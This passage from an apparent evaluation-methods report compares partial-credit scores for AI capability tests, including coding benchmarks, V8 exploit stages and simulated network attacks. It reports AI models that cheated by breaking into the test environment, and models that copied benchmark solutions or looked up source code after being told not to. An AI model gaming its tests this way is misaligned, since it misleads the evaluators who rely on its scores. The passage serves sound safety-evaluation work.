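METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Each relies on a guess about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Evaluators of hacking ability face a further complication, because breaking into the test environment itself demonstrates that ability.

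METR fell back on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

### Human time from graded scores

The ordinary time horizon counts each task only as a pass or a fail, which discards information if the task has a graded score. METR's July note describes a continuous time horizon for such tasks. The evaluator records how people's scores on a task rise with time, gives the task to a model with one fixed budget, and finds how long people needed to reach the model's score.

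If skilled people can make a program run 10% faster after 4 hours of work, 20% faster after 10 hours and 30% faster after 40 hours, a model that achieves a 20% speed-up has a continuous time horizon of 10 hours on this task. With a pass mark of 30%, this model would fail, as would a model that achieved no speed-up at all. METR considers the continuous version much more statistically efficient. But it requires human results at a range of time budgets instead of one time per task, and it adds nothing when people's progress looks like a single jump from failure to success, as it does when an attacker has to find a hidden string.

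The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which a model still does at least as well as people who spend the same amount. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Six models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved genuine speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

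The weakest models score zero on this measure too. The horizon is unstable if the human and model curves rise at similar rates, because a small error in either curve moves the crossing point a long way. The horizon has no finite value once a model beats people at every budget.

### Ability indices built from item difficulty

Human time is only a stand-in for difficulty. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. In its common form, a model with ability θ passes an item with difficulty b at this rate:

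P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a sets how sharply the item separates strong from weak models. METR's curve uses the same formula, with the logarithm of the 50% horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Item response theory instead estimates each item's difficulty b from which models passed it and which failed, so a short but tricky task can count as hard. An evaluator can then put models on one scale even if they took partly different tests.

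The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a widely used score that combines many benchmarks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. A single ability score can hide the specialised skill that a dangerous-capability test is meant to detect.

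It is also unclear how much improvement one point represents. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would mean a horizon about 1.7 times as long, while its software score would put it behind Fable 5.1. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a one-point rise need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. This objection weakens claims about the size of a gain or the speed of progress more than it weakens rankings.

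*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four item response models to METR's results, each with a different assumption about how ability grows over time. The models fit about equally well and give similar results for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

An index also cannot measure the difficulty of an item that every model has failed. The estimate of b can rise without limit, because an item slightly too hard for the models and an impossible one produce the same row of zeros. To place an unsolved dangerous task on the scale, an evaluator has to estimate its difficulty in some other way, such as by timing people on it.

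## Fraction of tests passed in code and exploit tasks

An evaluator can use automated tests to measure how close a failed programming attempt came to success. Each test runs the program and checks one result. A program that passes 30 of 50 tests usually does more of the job than one that passes 5. The tests require only the finished program, and in principle any solution that behaves correctly passes them.

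### Three scores from one set of tests

Many benchmarks of this kind copy the design of SWE-bench, which takes its problems from real software projects. The model gets the code from before a human developer changed it and writes a patch, which is a set of edits. Two kinds of hidden tests then check the patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, so they catch edits that break something else.

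An evaluator can compute three scores from these tests:

- strict success = 1 if every test of both kinds passes, otherwise 0
- raw fraction = tests passed / all tests
- repaired fraction = fail-to-pass tests that now pass / all fail-to-pass tests

Suppose that a task has 50 tests and the old code already passes 45 of them.

| Patch | Raw fraction | Repaired fraction | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
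| Empty | 45/50 = 90% | 0/5 = 0% | No |
| Repairs four tests, breaks none | 49/50 = 98% | 4/5 = 80% | No |
| Repairs all five, breaks one | 49/50 = 98% | 5/5 = 100% | No |
| Repairs all five, breaks none | 50/50 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% | Yes |

A model that does nothing gets 90% on the raw fraction, and real benchmarks have similar proportions of tests that already pass. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to update a software library from one release to the next. Its 48 tasks average 874 tests each, and about 81 of those fail beforehand, so empty patches would pass about 91% of all the tests.

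The raw fraction of tests passed can mislead even when the model writes a program from scratch, because a program that does no useful work may still pass a loose test. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and asks it to write a replacement. The benchmark excludes any test that a dummy program passes.

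The repaired fraction ignores damage to the rest of the code, as the third patch in the table shows. SWE-EVO therefore uses a stricter version, the Fix Rate, which equals the repaired fraction if all the pass-to-pass tests still pass and zero if any of them fails. This suits a company that wants to merge the patch, but it can hide progress. In one scaffold, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved one of the 48 tasks and had a Fix Rate of 2.08%, or 1/48, so it got no credit on the other 47, whether it had repaired nothing or had repaired some tests and broken others. For early warning, an evaluator should report repairs and breakages separately, since both can be computed from the same test logs.

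### Unequal and dependent tests

All these fractions count every test equally, but the tests differ in difficulty and often fail together. If a model gives a function a different name from the one the tests use, every test in that file may fail, so ten tests that depend on the same function provide much less information than ten independent ones. A serious error in the central calculation, however, may cause only one test to fail.

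Evaluators can give the tests different weights. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from the command line, scores each task this way, where sᵢ is the score on check i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is its weight:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The weights can change which model scores higher. Suppose a task has eight easy tests and two hard ones. Model A passes all the easy tests and neither hard one, while model B passes both hard tests but none of the easy ones. With equal weights, A scores 80% and B scores 20%. If each hard test has a weight of 5 and each easy test a weight of 1, A scores 8/18, or 44%, and B scores 10/18, or 56%. The right weights can't be determined from the test results, so an evaluator should choose them before seeing any model's results.

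The evaluator also chooses weights when averaging over tasks. SWE-EVO weights every task equally. Pooling all the fail-to-pass tests would give most of the weight to one task, which has 2,774 of the benchmark's roughly 3,900 such tests.

### A high fraction without the hard part

A model may pass most of the tests without solving the problem that makes a task difficult. For example, a model's replacement for a database program could handle the help text, options and simple queries correctly but fail whenever a query combines several tables. If the test suite has 300 tests of the simple features and 15 of combined queries, the program scores 95%.

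Test suites can easily end up with this imbalance, because the number of tests for a feature need not reflect how hard it is to build. In ProgramBench, an AI agent writes the tests and tries to make them run as many lines of the original program as possible. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed does not reliably match the share of the program that works. They consider the share of tests passed meaningful only for comparing models.

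This is a particular problem for early warning. If a dangerous task has nine routine parts and one that requires rare skill, a model's score could rise from 20% to 90% without any improvement on the part whose difficulty protects the public. An evaluator can reduce this risk by marking in advance which tests cover the hard part and reporting their results separately.

Strict success has the opposite weakness on large test suites, for the same reason that it hides progress on tasks with many steps. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, so a model that passed each one independently with 99% probability would pass all of them only 0.04% of the time.

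### Partial and strict scores side by side

Several recent benchmarks publish both kinds of score. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents add a substantial feature to existing software or build it from scratch. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has tasks that require coordinated changes in at least two repositories (separately stored codebases).

| Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Strict success | Partial score |
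|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO, 48 tasks | GPT-5.4 in SWE-agent | 25.0% | Fix Rate of 34.0% |
| FeatureBench, 200 tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex | 12.5% | Repaired fraction of 41.7% |
| FeatureBench, 200 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands | 10.5% | Repaired fraction of 45.5% |
| WideSWE, 120 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI | 42.5% | 63.6% of repositories fully correct |
| ProgramBench, 200 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent | 0% | At least 95% of tests passed on 3.0% of tasks |

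The gap between the two scores depends heavily on the scoring rules. On FeatureBench, the partial scores are three to four times the strict ones. On SWE-EVO, the Fix Rate is only about a third higher than strict success, partly because breaking even one test that already passed sets it to zero. About 19% of SWE-EVO's tasks also have only one fail-to-pass test, so they can't earn partial credit, while every FeatureBench task has at least ten. The size of the gap therefore can't be used to compare how close models are to success on different benchmarks.

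WideSWE's partial score shows how much of a failed task the agent completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed at least one repository in 83% of tasks, but completed every repository in only 42.5%. In 48 of its 69 failures, one repository passed all its fail-to-pass tests while another did not. In one failed task, the agent made the sending and receiving programs agree on the wrong data format. Its own tests passed because they contained the same mistake, so evaluators need hidden tests written independently of the agent.

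Applying a threshold to partial scores can hide the differences between models that those scores are meant to show. In ProgramBench, none of the nine models fully solved a task. Counting the tasks where a model passed at least 95% of tests separated only the top three (Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and left the other six tied at zero, although the fraction of tests passed still differed between models.

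The two scores sometimes rank models differently. GPT-5.1-Codex solved more FeatureBench tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 but had a lower repaired fraction. In SWE-agent on SWE-EVO, GPT-5.2 solved more tasks than GPT-5 (22.9% against 20.8%) but had a lower Fix Rate (30.2% against 31.5%). These reversals may be due to chance, since the strict leads were four tasks out of 200 on FeatureBench and one out of 48 on SWE-EVO. Le and colleagues give a 95% interval of 15% to 39% for GPT-5.4's strict score of 25.0% on SWE-EVO.

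The repaired fraction can detect a change that strict success misses. Sydney Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in two configurations of one scaffold. The first ended the run when the conversation filled the context window. The second shortened old tool outputs to free space and intervened when the agent repeated itself.

| Benchmark | Strict success, first and second configuration | Mean repaired fraction, first and second configuration |
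|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 43 and 72 tasks | 28% and 49% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 31 and 72 tasks | 15% and 33% |
| FeatureBench, 183 tasks | 2 and 3 tasks | 10.5% and 19.6% |

On FeatureBench, the model succeeded twice in one configuration and three times in the other, too few successes to support any conclusion. The fraction of tests it repaired nearly doubled, however, and a paired test across tasks gave p < 0.0001. Evaluators want a metric this sensitive when a model fails most tasks. The model's weights were the same in both configurations, so the entire gain came from elicitation.

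### When the tests are wrong

Both strict and partial scores depend on tests that accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones. OpenAI's 2026 audits showed that the tests in two of the most widely used coding benchmarks often fail to do this.

Software engineers had already screened the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

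The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only a particular implementation. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name causes an import error before the tests run, so its strict score is zero and its repaired fraction can be zero too.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One problem came from a code change that fixed three issues, but the problem description covered only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two, so a complete answer to the stated problem looks like partial progress.

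Models can pass faulty tests if they have seen the solution in training. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's chain of thought showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. On such problems, a rising score may reflect better recall of the benchmark.

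OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Investigators working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

Some of these faults raise scores, such as weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The human reviewers picked weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those successes came from broken tasks.

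OpenAI has a stake in how its own models score, but independent sources give its findings some support. In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. ProgramBench blocks internet access for a similar reason. When Yang and colleagues allowed access but told models not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models, mostly for looking up the source code.

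Repairing the tests takes manual work. Wang and colleagues compared WideSWE's tests with the original requests and removed requirements that the task did not justify. For example, one test required an error message to contain certain words, so they removed that requirement but still checked for the right type of error. They then confirmed that the revised tests still rejected the old code and accepted the reference solution. Even good tests don't measure whether code is well organised or easy to maintain, so a grader has to judge that.

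### Levels of success in exploit tasks

An exploit is a program that uses a fault in other software to make it do something its owner did not allow. The attacker usually has to reach the faulty code, trigger the fault, gain partial control and then take over the program. Some benchmarks give credit at only one of these stages. CyberGym, an earlier benchmark, mainly counts an attempt as successful when the agent crashes the faulty program. *ExploitGym* (2026) requires a complete exploit, which the agent proves by submitting a hidden string that it can obtain only by running code without authorisation.

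*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades the stages in between. It defines 16 capabilities in five tiers and tests models on 41 known faults in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A program checks each capability by running what the agent submits, so an agent gets no credit for only claiming success. For the two lowest tiers, the program checks which lines of code ran and whether the faulty and repaired versions of V8 behave differently. For the higher tiers, it sets challenges with random values. The table shows the number of faults on which each model reached each level in at least one of three runs. The last two rows belong to the top tier.

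| Level | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggers the fault | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Gains partial control inside the engine's protective barrier | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Gains control beyond the barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
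| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was an Anthropic model with restricted access, and the other four were publicly available. Counting only crashes would have put GPT-5.5 at 27 and Mythos Preview at 37, which greatly understates the difference between them. Counting only complete exploits would have given all four public models zero and hidden the large difference between GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5.

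The lowest level is nearly useless for comparison, because Lee and Brumley give the agent the patch that fixed the fault, which shows where the faulty code is. The level just above the highest one current models reach is the most informative for early warning. For this reason, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which uses the same levels, reports the share of runs that reach the second-highest level or above.

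Success at one level only roughly predicts success at the next. Mythos Preview got beyond the barrier on 21 of the 35 faults where it gained partial control, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2 of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained partial control on more faults than GPT-5.5 but never got beyond the barrier. ExploitBench compares models from about the same time, so it can't show whether success at the middle levels reliably rises before models produce complete exploits.

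The levels are ordered but not equally spaced. On the faults that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it typically gained its first partial control within about 40 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action, and completed the exploit between turns 110 and 200. Adding up the 16 capabilities would hide this uneven spacing. Only two of them are in the top level, so a model that achieved all the others would score 14 out of 16, or 88%, without being able to take over the program. Reporting the counts at each level avoids this problem.

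These results are also upper bounds on typical performance, because they count the best of three runs. For the typical fault that Mythos Preview fully exploited, two of the three runs produced a complete exploit. The results also depend on elicitation. When the test software reminded models to submit partial work and keep going, GPT-5.5 gained partial control on 22 faults, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 8, down from 16.

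Other benchmarks make an intermediate level of capability the goal of the task. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) has 45 tasks on the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task requires the agent to achieve one of five specific capabilities, and a program checks that it did so and did not merely crash the system. Each task is scored pass or fail, but the set as a whole gives a graded result.

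Even the highest level differs between benchmarks. ExploitGym accepts any route to running unauthorised code, while ExploitBench accepts only routes that match an attack on a deployed browser. Lee and Brumley consider ExploitGym's rule better for finding how many faults allow any code execution, and their own better for measuring how close an agent gets to a realistic attack. Success rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

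### Subtask scores in capture-the-flag exercises

A capture-the-flag exercise normally gives only a pass or a fail. *Cybench* (2024) adds subtasks, each a question with a known answer, such as which file contains the account credentials. The agent gets the questions one at a time, with a limited number of steps and one chance to answer each. The score is the share of subtasks that the agent answers correctly.

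The questions also guide the agent. An agent asked which file contains the credentials learns that there are credentials to find and that they are in a file. A subtask score therefore measures performance with help, and an evaluator can't treat it as progress made without help.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* gives partial credit without asking the agent questions. It turns a published solution to each challenge into a list of checkpoints, such as identifying a service or recovering a password. The agent attempts the whole challenge, then an automated evaluator reads the record of the run and marks each checkpoint as passed or failed. The score is the number of checkpoints passed.

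If the task had one checkpoint each for finding the service, recovering the password, logging in and reaching the hidden string, the two failing models at the start of this report would score 0 and 3 out of 4. These scores separate the models, but the second isn't necessarily three-quarters of the way to success, since the last step may be much harder than the others.

The method works best when a challenge has only one solution, as did every challenge in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* If an agent found a shortcut that skipped the password, a checklist would give it a lower score for a better attack. Published solutions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case early checkpoints could measure recall. Simulated networks usually have several routes of attack, so evaluators often measure progress by what the agent has gained access to.

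## Progress measured from the state of an agent's environment

An evaluator can score an agent by inspecting what it has changed, such as files created, accounts opened, database entries edited or machines now under its control. If an agent reports that it has submitted an expense claim, the evaluator checks the expense system for a claim with the right amount instead of relying on the report. This method works through any API, but the evaluator has to control the environment well enough to read its state and reset it between runs.

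### From a goal to a score

The evaluator first defines the goal state, the condition the environment should be in when the work is done. For the expense claim, this might be one submitted claim with the right amount, the right account code and all the receipts attached.

The evaluator then splits the goal state into checks, such as whether the amount field contains 412.50. Each check should fail in the untouched environment. Otherwise an agent that does nothing will earn credit, as an empty patch does when the score is the raw fraction of tests passed. The evaluator also decides how much each check counts and whether the agent has to satisfy the checks in order. A program runs the checks, either once at the end or repeatedly during the run, and combines the results into a score.

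*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, applies this method to 108 long tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark has its own copies of services such as email, banking and team chat, so its checks can read their contents. Tasks have about 27 checks on average. These apply to the final state in no fixed order, so different solutions can earn credit.

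Programs do most of the checking. Some requirements need judgement, such as whether an edited image looks right, and for these a model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. These questions account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task.

The benchmark's developers tested the checks in three stages. A coding agent wrote tests of the scoring rules, two people completed each task, and several strong agents attempted it. The developers looked for solutions that earned credit without completing the task, and for correct solutions that lost credit. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route but the check covers only the waypoints, a driving route will pass.

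### Ways to combine the checks

The simplest score is a checklist fraction, the share of checks that pass. It requires no theory of how the task unfolds, but it counts each check as a separate achievement.

Another option is to compare the whole environment with the goal state. If the goal is a spreadsheet with 200 correct cells and 190 are correct, the similarity is 95%. An evaluator should subtract the similarity that existed at the start:

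progress = (similarity now − similarity at start) / (1 − similarity at start)

If 180 of a spreadsheet's 200 cells were correct at the start and 190 are correct now, the agent's progress is 50%. Similarity to the target spreadsheet does not measure the remaining work, because one wrong formula may cause all ten remaining errors. A good solution may also lower similarity temporarily, for instance when an agent clears a damaged column before rebuilding it. Evaluators can allow for this by recording the progress rate, which is the highest similarity the agent has reached so far in the run.

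Tasks with several routes need a dependency graph, which records what the agent must have before it can take each step. *CyScenarioBench*, a hacking benchmark from the AI-testing company Irregular, records these dependencies in attack trees.

Suppose an attacker can copy a database in two ways. One route is to find a password, use it to take over an administrator's computer, and copy the database from there. The other is to take over a backup server that already has a copy. A checklist of all four states gives misleading scores:

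| What the agent has achieved | Checklist fraction | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Password | 25% | 2 |
| Password and administrator's computer | 50% | 1 |
| Backup server | 25% | 1 |
| Backup server and database copied | 50% | 0 |

The agent that copied the database gets the same checklist score as one that did not. Counting the fewest steps left separates them, but it gives no credit for having the password, because an agent with nothing is also two steps from the goal through the backup server. The count also treats all steps as equally hard.

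If a task has only one route and each step depends on the one before, the evaluator can record the furthest step the agent reached. This is easy to understand and hard to inflate, but it doesn't measure the skills needed for steps the agent didn't reach. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example. Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to finish a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the result doesn't show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

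### Steps of unequal difficulty

Steps, like software tests, can differ greatly in difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method for rating the difficulty of each step in a hacking scenario. The scenario's authors score the skills that a step requires against written descriptions, and each extra point stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. The step scores s₁ to sₙ combine as follows, before a separate addition of up to two points for planning the whole operation:

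combined score = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

In a ten-step example based on a Russian espionage group's methods, moving to a second computer scores 3.4 and collecting files there scores 0.8. The whole scenario scores 5.4, including 0.84 for planning. By this formula, the move accounts for about 30% of the steps' combined difficulty and the file collection for about 1%, compared with 10% each if every step counted equally.

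Irregular calls the scale subjective. The scale also measures difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for models. In *OSWorld 2.0*, only 11% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. A person can easily close a moving pop-up window, for example, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots often clicks where the window used to be. Weights based on human difficulty can therefore be largest for steps that aren't the hardest for an agent.

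### Partial and full completion on OSWorld 2.0

Researchers publish two percentages for OSWorld 2.0. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks with a perfect score, and partial accuracy is the average score over all 108 tasks (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026). The last column below is calculated from the other two and gives the average score on the tasks a model did not complete. "Batched" means the model could send several actions at once.

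| Model | Binary accuracy | Partial accuracy | Average score on incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3, single actions | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

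Comparing a partial score with a binary score is misleading, whether the comparison is between models or between benchmarks. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 has a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%. Sonnet 4.6's partial score of 41.5% is twice Opus 4.8's binary score but lower than its partial score. Opus 4.8 also scores 83.5% on a verified version of the older OSWorld, which uses pass-or-fail scoring. Comparing that figure with 54.8% instead of 20.6% would hide most of the drop between the two benchmarks.

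The two scores also don't always rise together. When Opus 4.7 could batch its actions, it completed about five more tasks, but its partial score hardly changed. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks than the batched Opus 4.7, but its partial score was 0.6 points higher, which may be chance. Partial scores were most useful on the longest tasks. No plotted model completed a task estimated to take a person more than 163 minutes, but partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

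Partial scores from different scaffolds aren't comparable either. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets its agent use shell commands as well as the mouse and keyboard, while the benchmark's main baselines typically use only the graphical interface.

### Subgoals that have to be completed in order

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with the opposite structure. It has 305 desktop tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals, and the agent has to complete each subgoal before it can start the next. A model judges the agent's progress, instead of a program that checks the final state. The model reads the whole trajectory, including the screenshots, and marks the step at which the agent completed each subgoal. It agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second human. It was much worse than people at telling whether a subgoal was possible, so the benchmark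 uses human labels for that.

Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks and 85.6% of the feasible subgoals, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% and 93.1%. If every task had the same number of feasible subgoals, Opus 5 would have missed about 59% of them in the average failed task, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 27%. Opus 5 therefore seems to have failed slightly fewer tasks, but earlier or more completely.

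The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues find it reassuring that the model ranked itself below four others on whole tasks. But on subgoals, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places, so the comparison of partial scores needs a judge from another company.

### Steps completed on The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The network has four subnets and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. The network has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

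The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. In their study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues score a run by the share of steps it has completed. They treat each advance as a submitted answer, so a run keeps its credit even if it later loses progress. The agent learns only whether it has completed the whole attack, so the scoring doesn't guide it towards the next step.

Each of five models made five runs of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, levelled off before the cap, apparently because it couldn't get any further. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high but not perfect average. The other three, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were still advancing at 100 million tokens.

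The plateau rule that McFadyen and colleagues use sets a low bar for "still advancing", a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. One extra step in one of five runs during the second half of the budget raises the average by 0.6 points, which is a slope of about 2. A single step in one run can therefore make a curve count as rising, and a curve is flat only if no run completed a new step after 50 million tokens.

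In earlier AISI tests with ten runs per model, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. That version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI reports that a newer version of the model, the one McFadyen and colleagues tested, finished in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 finished in three.

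### What an average of 16 steps can mean

An average of 16 steps out of 32 is compatible with very different results, as three imaginary sets of ten runs show:

| Results of ten runs | Average steps | Runs that finish | Chance of a finish in five more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten stop after step 16 | 16 | 0 | Unknown, possibly zero |
| Two finish, eight stop after step 12 | 16 | 2 | About 67% |
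| Five finish, five never complete a step | 16 | 5 | About 97% |

In the first case, something at step 17 blocks the model every time, and the attack may be far beyond its ability. In the last case, the model can complete the whole attack, but half of its runs fail at the start, perhaps because of a bad first decision or a fault in the test software.

If the steps form a single chain, the average is the sum of the shares of runs that reach each step:

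average steps = share reaching step 1 + share reaching step 2 + … + share reaching step 32

These 32 shares give much more information than their sum. In the first case they are 100% up to step 16 and 0% afterwards, and in the last they are 50% throughout. Evaluators can also use them to estimate the chance of finishing by multiplying the success rates of successive stages. AISI's charts show the lowest and highest run around each average, which would reveal a wide spread but not how many runs finished.

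### Where cyber agents stall

In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied where agents stop making progress while moving through a company network. An expert in offensive security planned two attacks, carried them out by hand and split them into nine and ten subtasks, each with criteria for success. The agents worked in three modes. In the first, they received the expert's subtasks in order. In the second, they wrote their own subtasks from the objective. In the third, they worked with full autonomy, starting with only the objective and what they could observe.

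For each combination of model, attack and mode, Lohrasbi and colleagues kept only the run with the most judge-verified progress, so the results describe each model's best observed performance, not its usual one. Even so, no agent following the expert's list reached the last three of the ten subtasks in the second attack, and GPT-4o mini did not complete the first subtask.

The researchers also measured where agents spent unusual effort. For each subtask in the expert's list, they calculated how many standard deviations a model's tokens, attempts and time were above or below the average for all the models, then added up only the amounts above average. This gives a graded score even for subtasks that every model completed. But the score is relative, so adding a new model can change the scores of the old ones, and a subtask that takes every model the same effort scores zero.

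Five AI judges then read each full trajectory to find the last completed stage and what held the agent back. Agents often repeated a failed assumption in a new form. Some assumed that credentials for one account would work for another, and switched tools when that failed. In the first attack, the judges saw no meaningful change of approach in 5 of 20 judgements when agents had the expert's list, 15 of 20 when they wrote their own, and all 20 when they were fully autonomous. In the second attack, the count was 20 of 20 even with the list. These counts come from only a few selected runs, so they don't show how common the problem is.

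The study also shows why evaluators should inspect the environment directly. During each run, a validator, which was the same model as the agent, read the output of the agent's commands and decided whether the agent could move on. Validators sometimes accepted weak evidence, such as a new file or process, or text that a command had merely echoed. If the subtask was to install remote-control software on a second machine, a process that started there did not prove that the attacker could control the machine. Checking for a working connection from that machine would have shown whether the attacker could.

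A separate judge rated how cautious the validators' explanations were on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations of success scored 0.70 and explanations of failure scored 0.92. Lohrasbi and colleagues had no human labels, so these ratings don't show how often the validators were wrong.

### Progress that the agent later undoes

An agent can reach an intermediate state and then lose it, for example by overwriting a correct file. OSWorld 2.0 scores the final state, so the agent gets no credit for the lost one. OSWorld-Pro and The Last Ones still give credit for it. An agent that passes 20 of 30 checks and then breaks 8 of those 20 would score 40% under OSWorld 2.0's rule and 67% under the other.

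For office work, the final state is usually the right one to score. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks send the agent new messages while it works that can change the requirements. In one purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget. An agent that ignored both messages might have had a correct entry early on, and keeping credit for that entry would reward out-of-date work.

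For early warning, an evaluator usually wants to know whether the agent could reach the state at all. Checking only the final state can miss even a complete success. Both attacks in Lohrasbi and colleagues' study, for example, end with the agent restoring the original state or removing its traces. A perfect run would leave little to find at the end, so the checks have to run during the attack. The evaluator can score both the states reached during a run and the final state, and a large gap between the two scores means that the agent reaches useful states but doesn't maintain them.

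### Lucky progress

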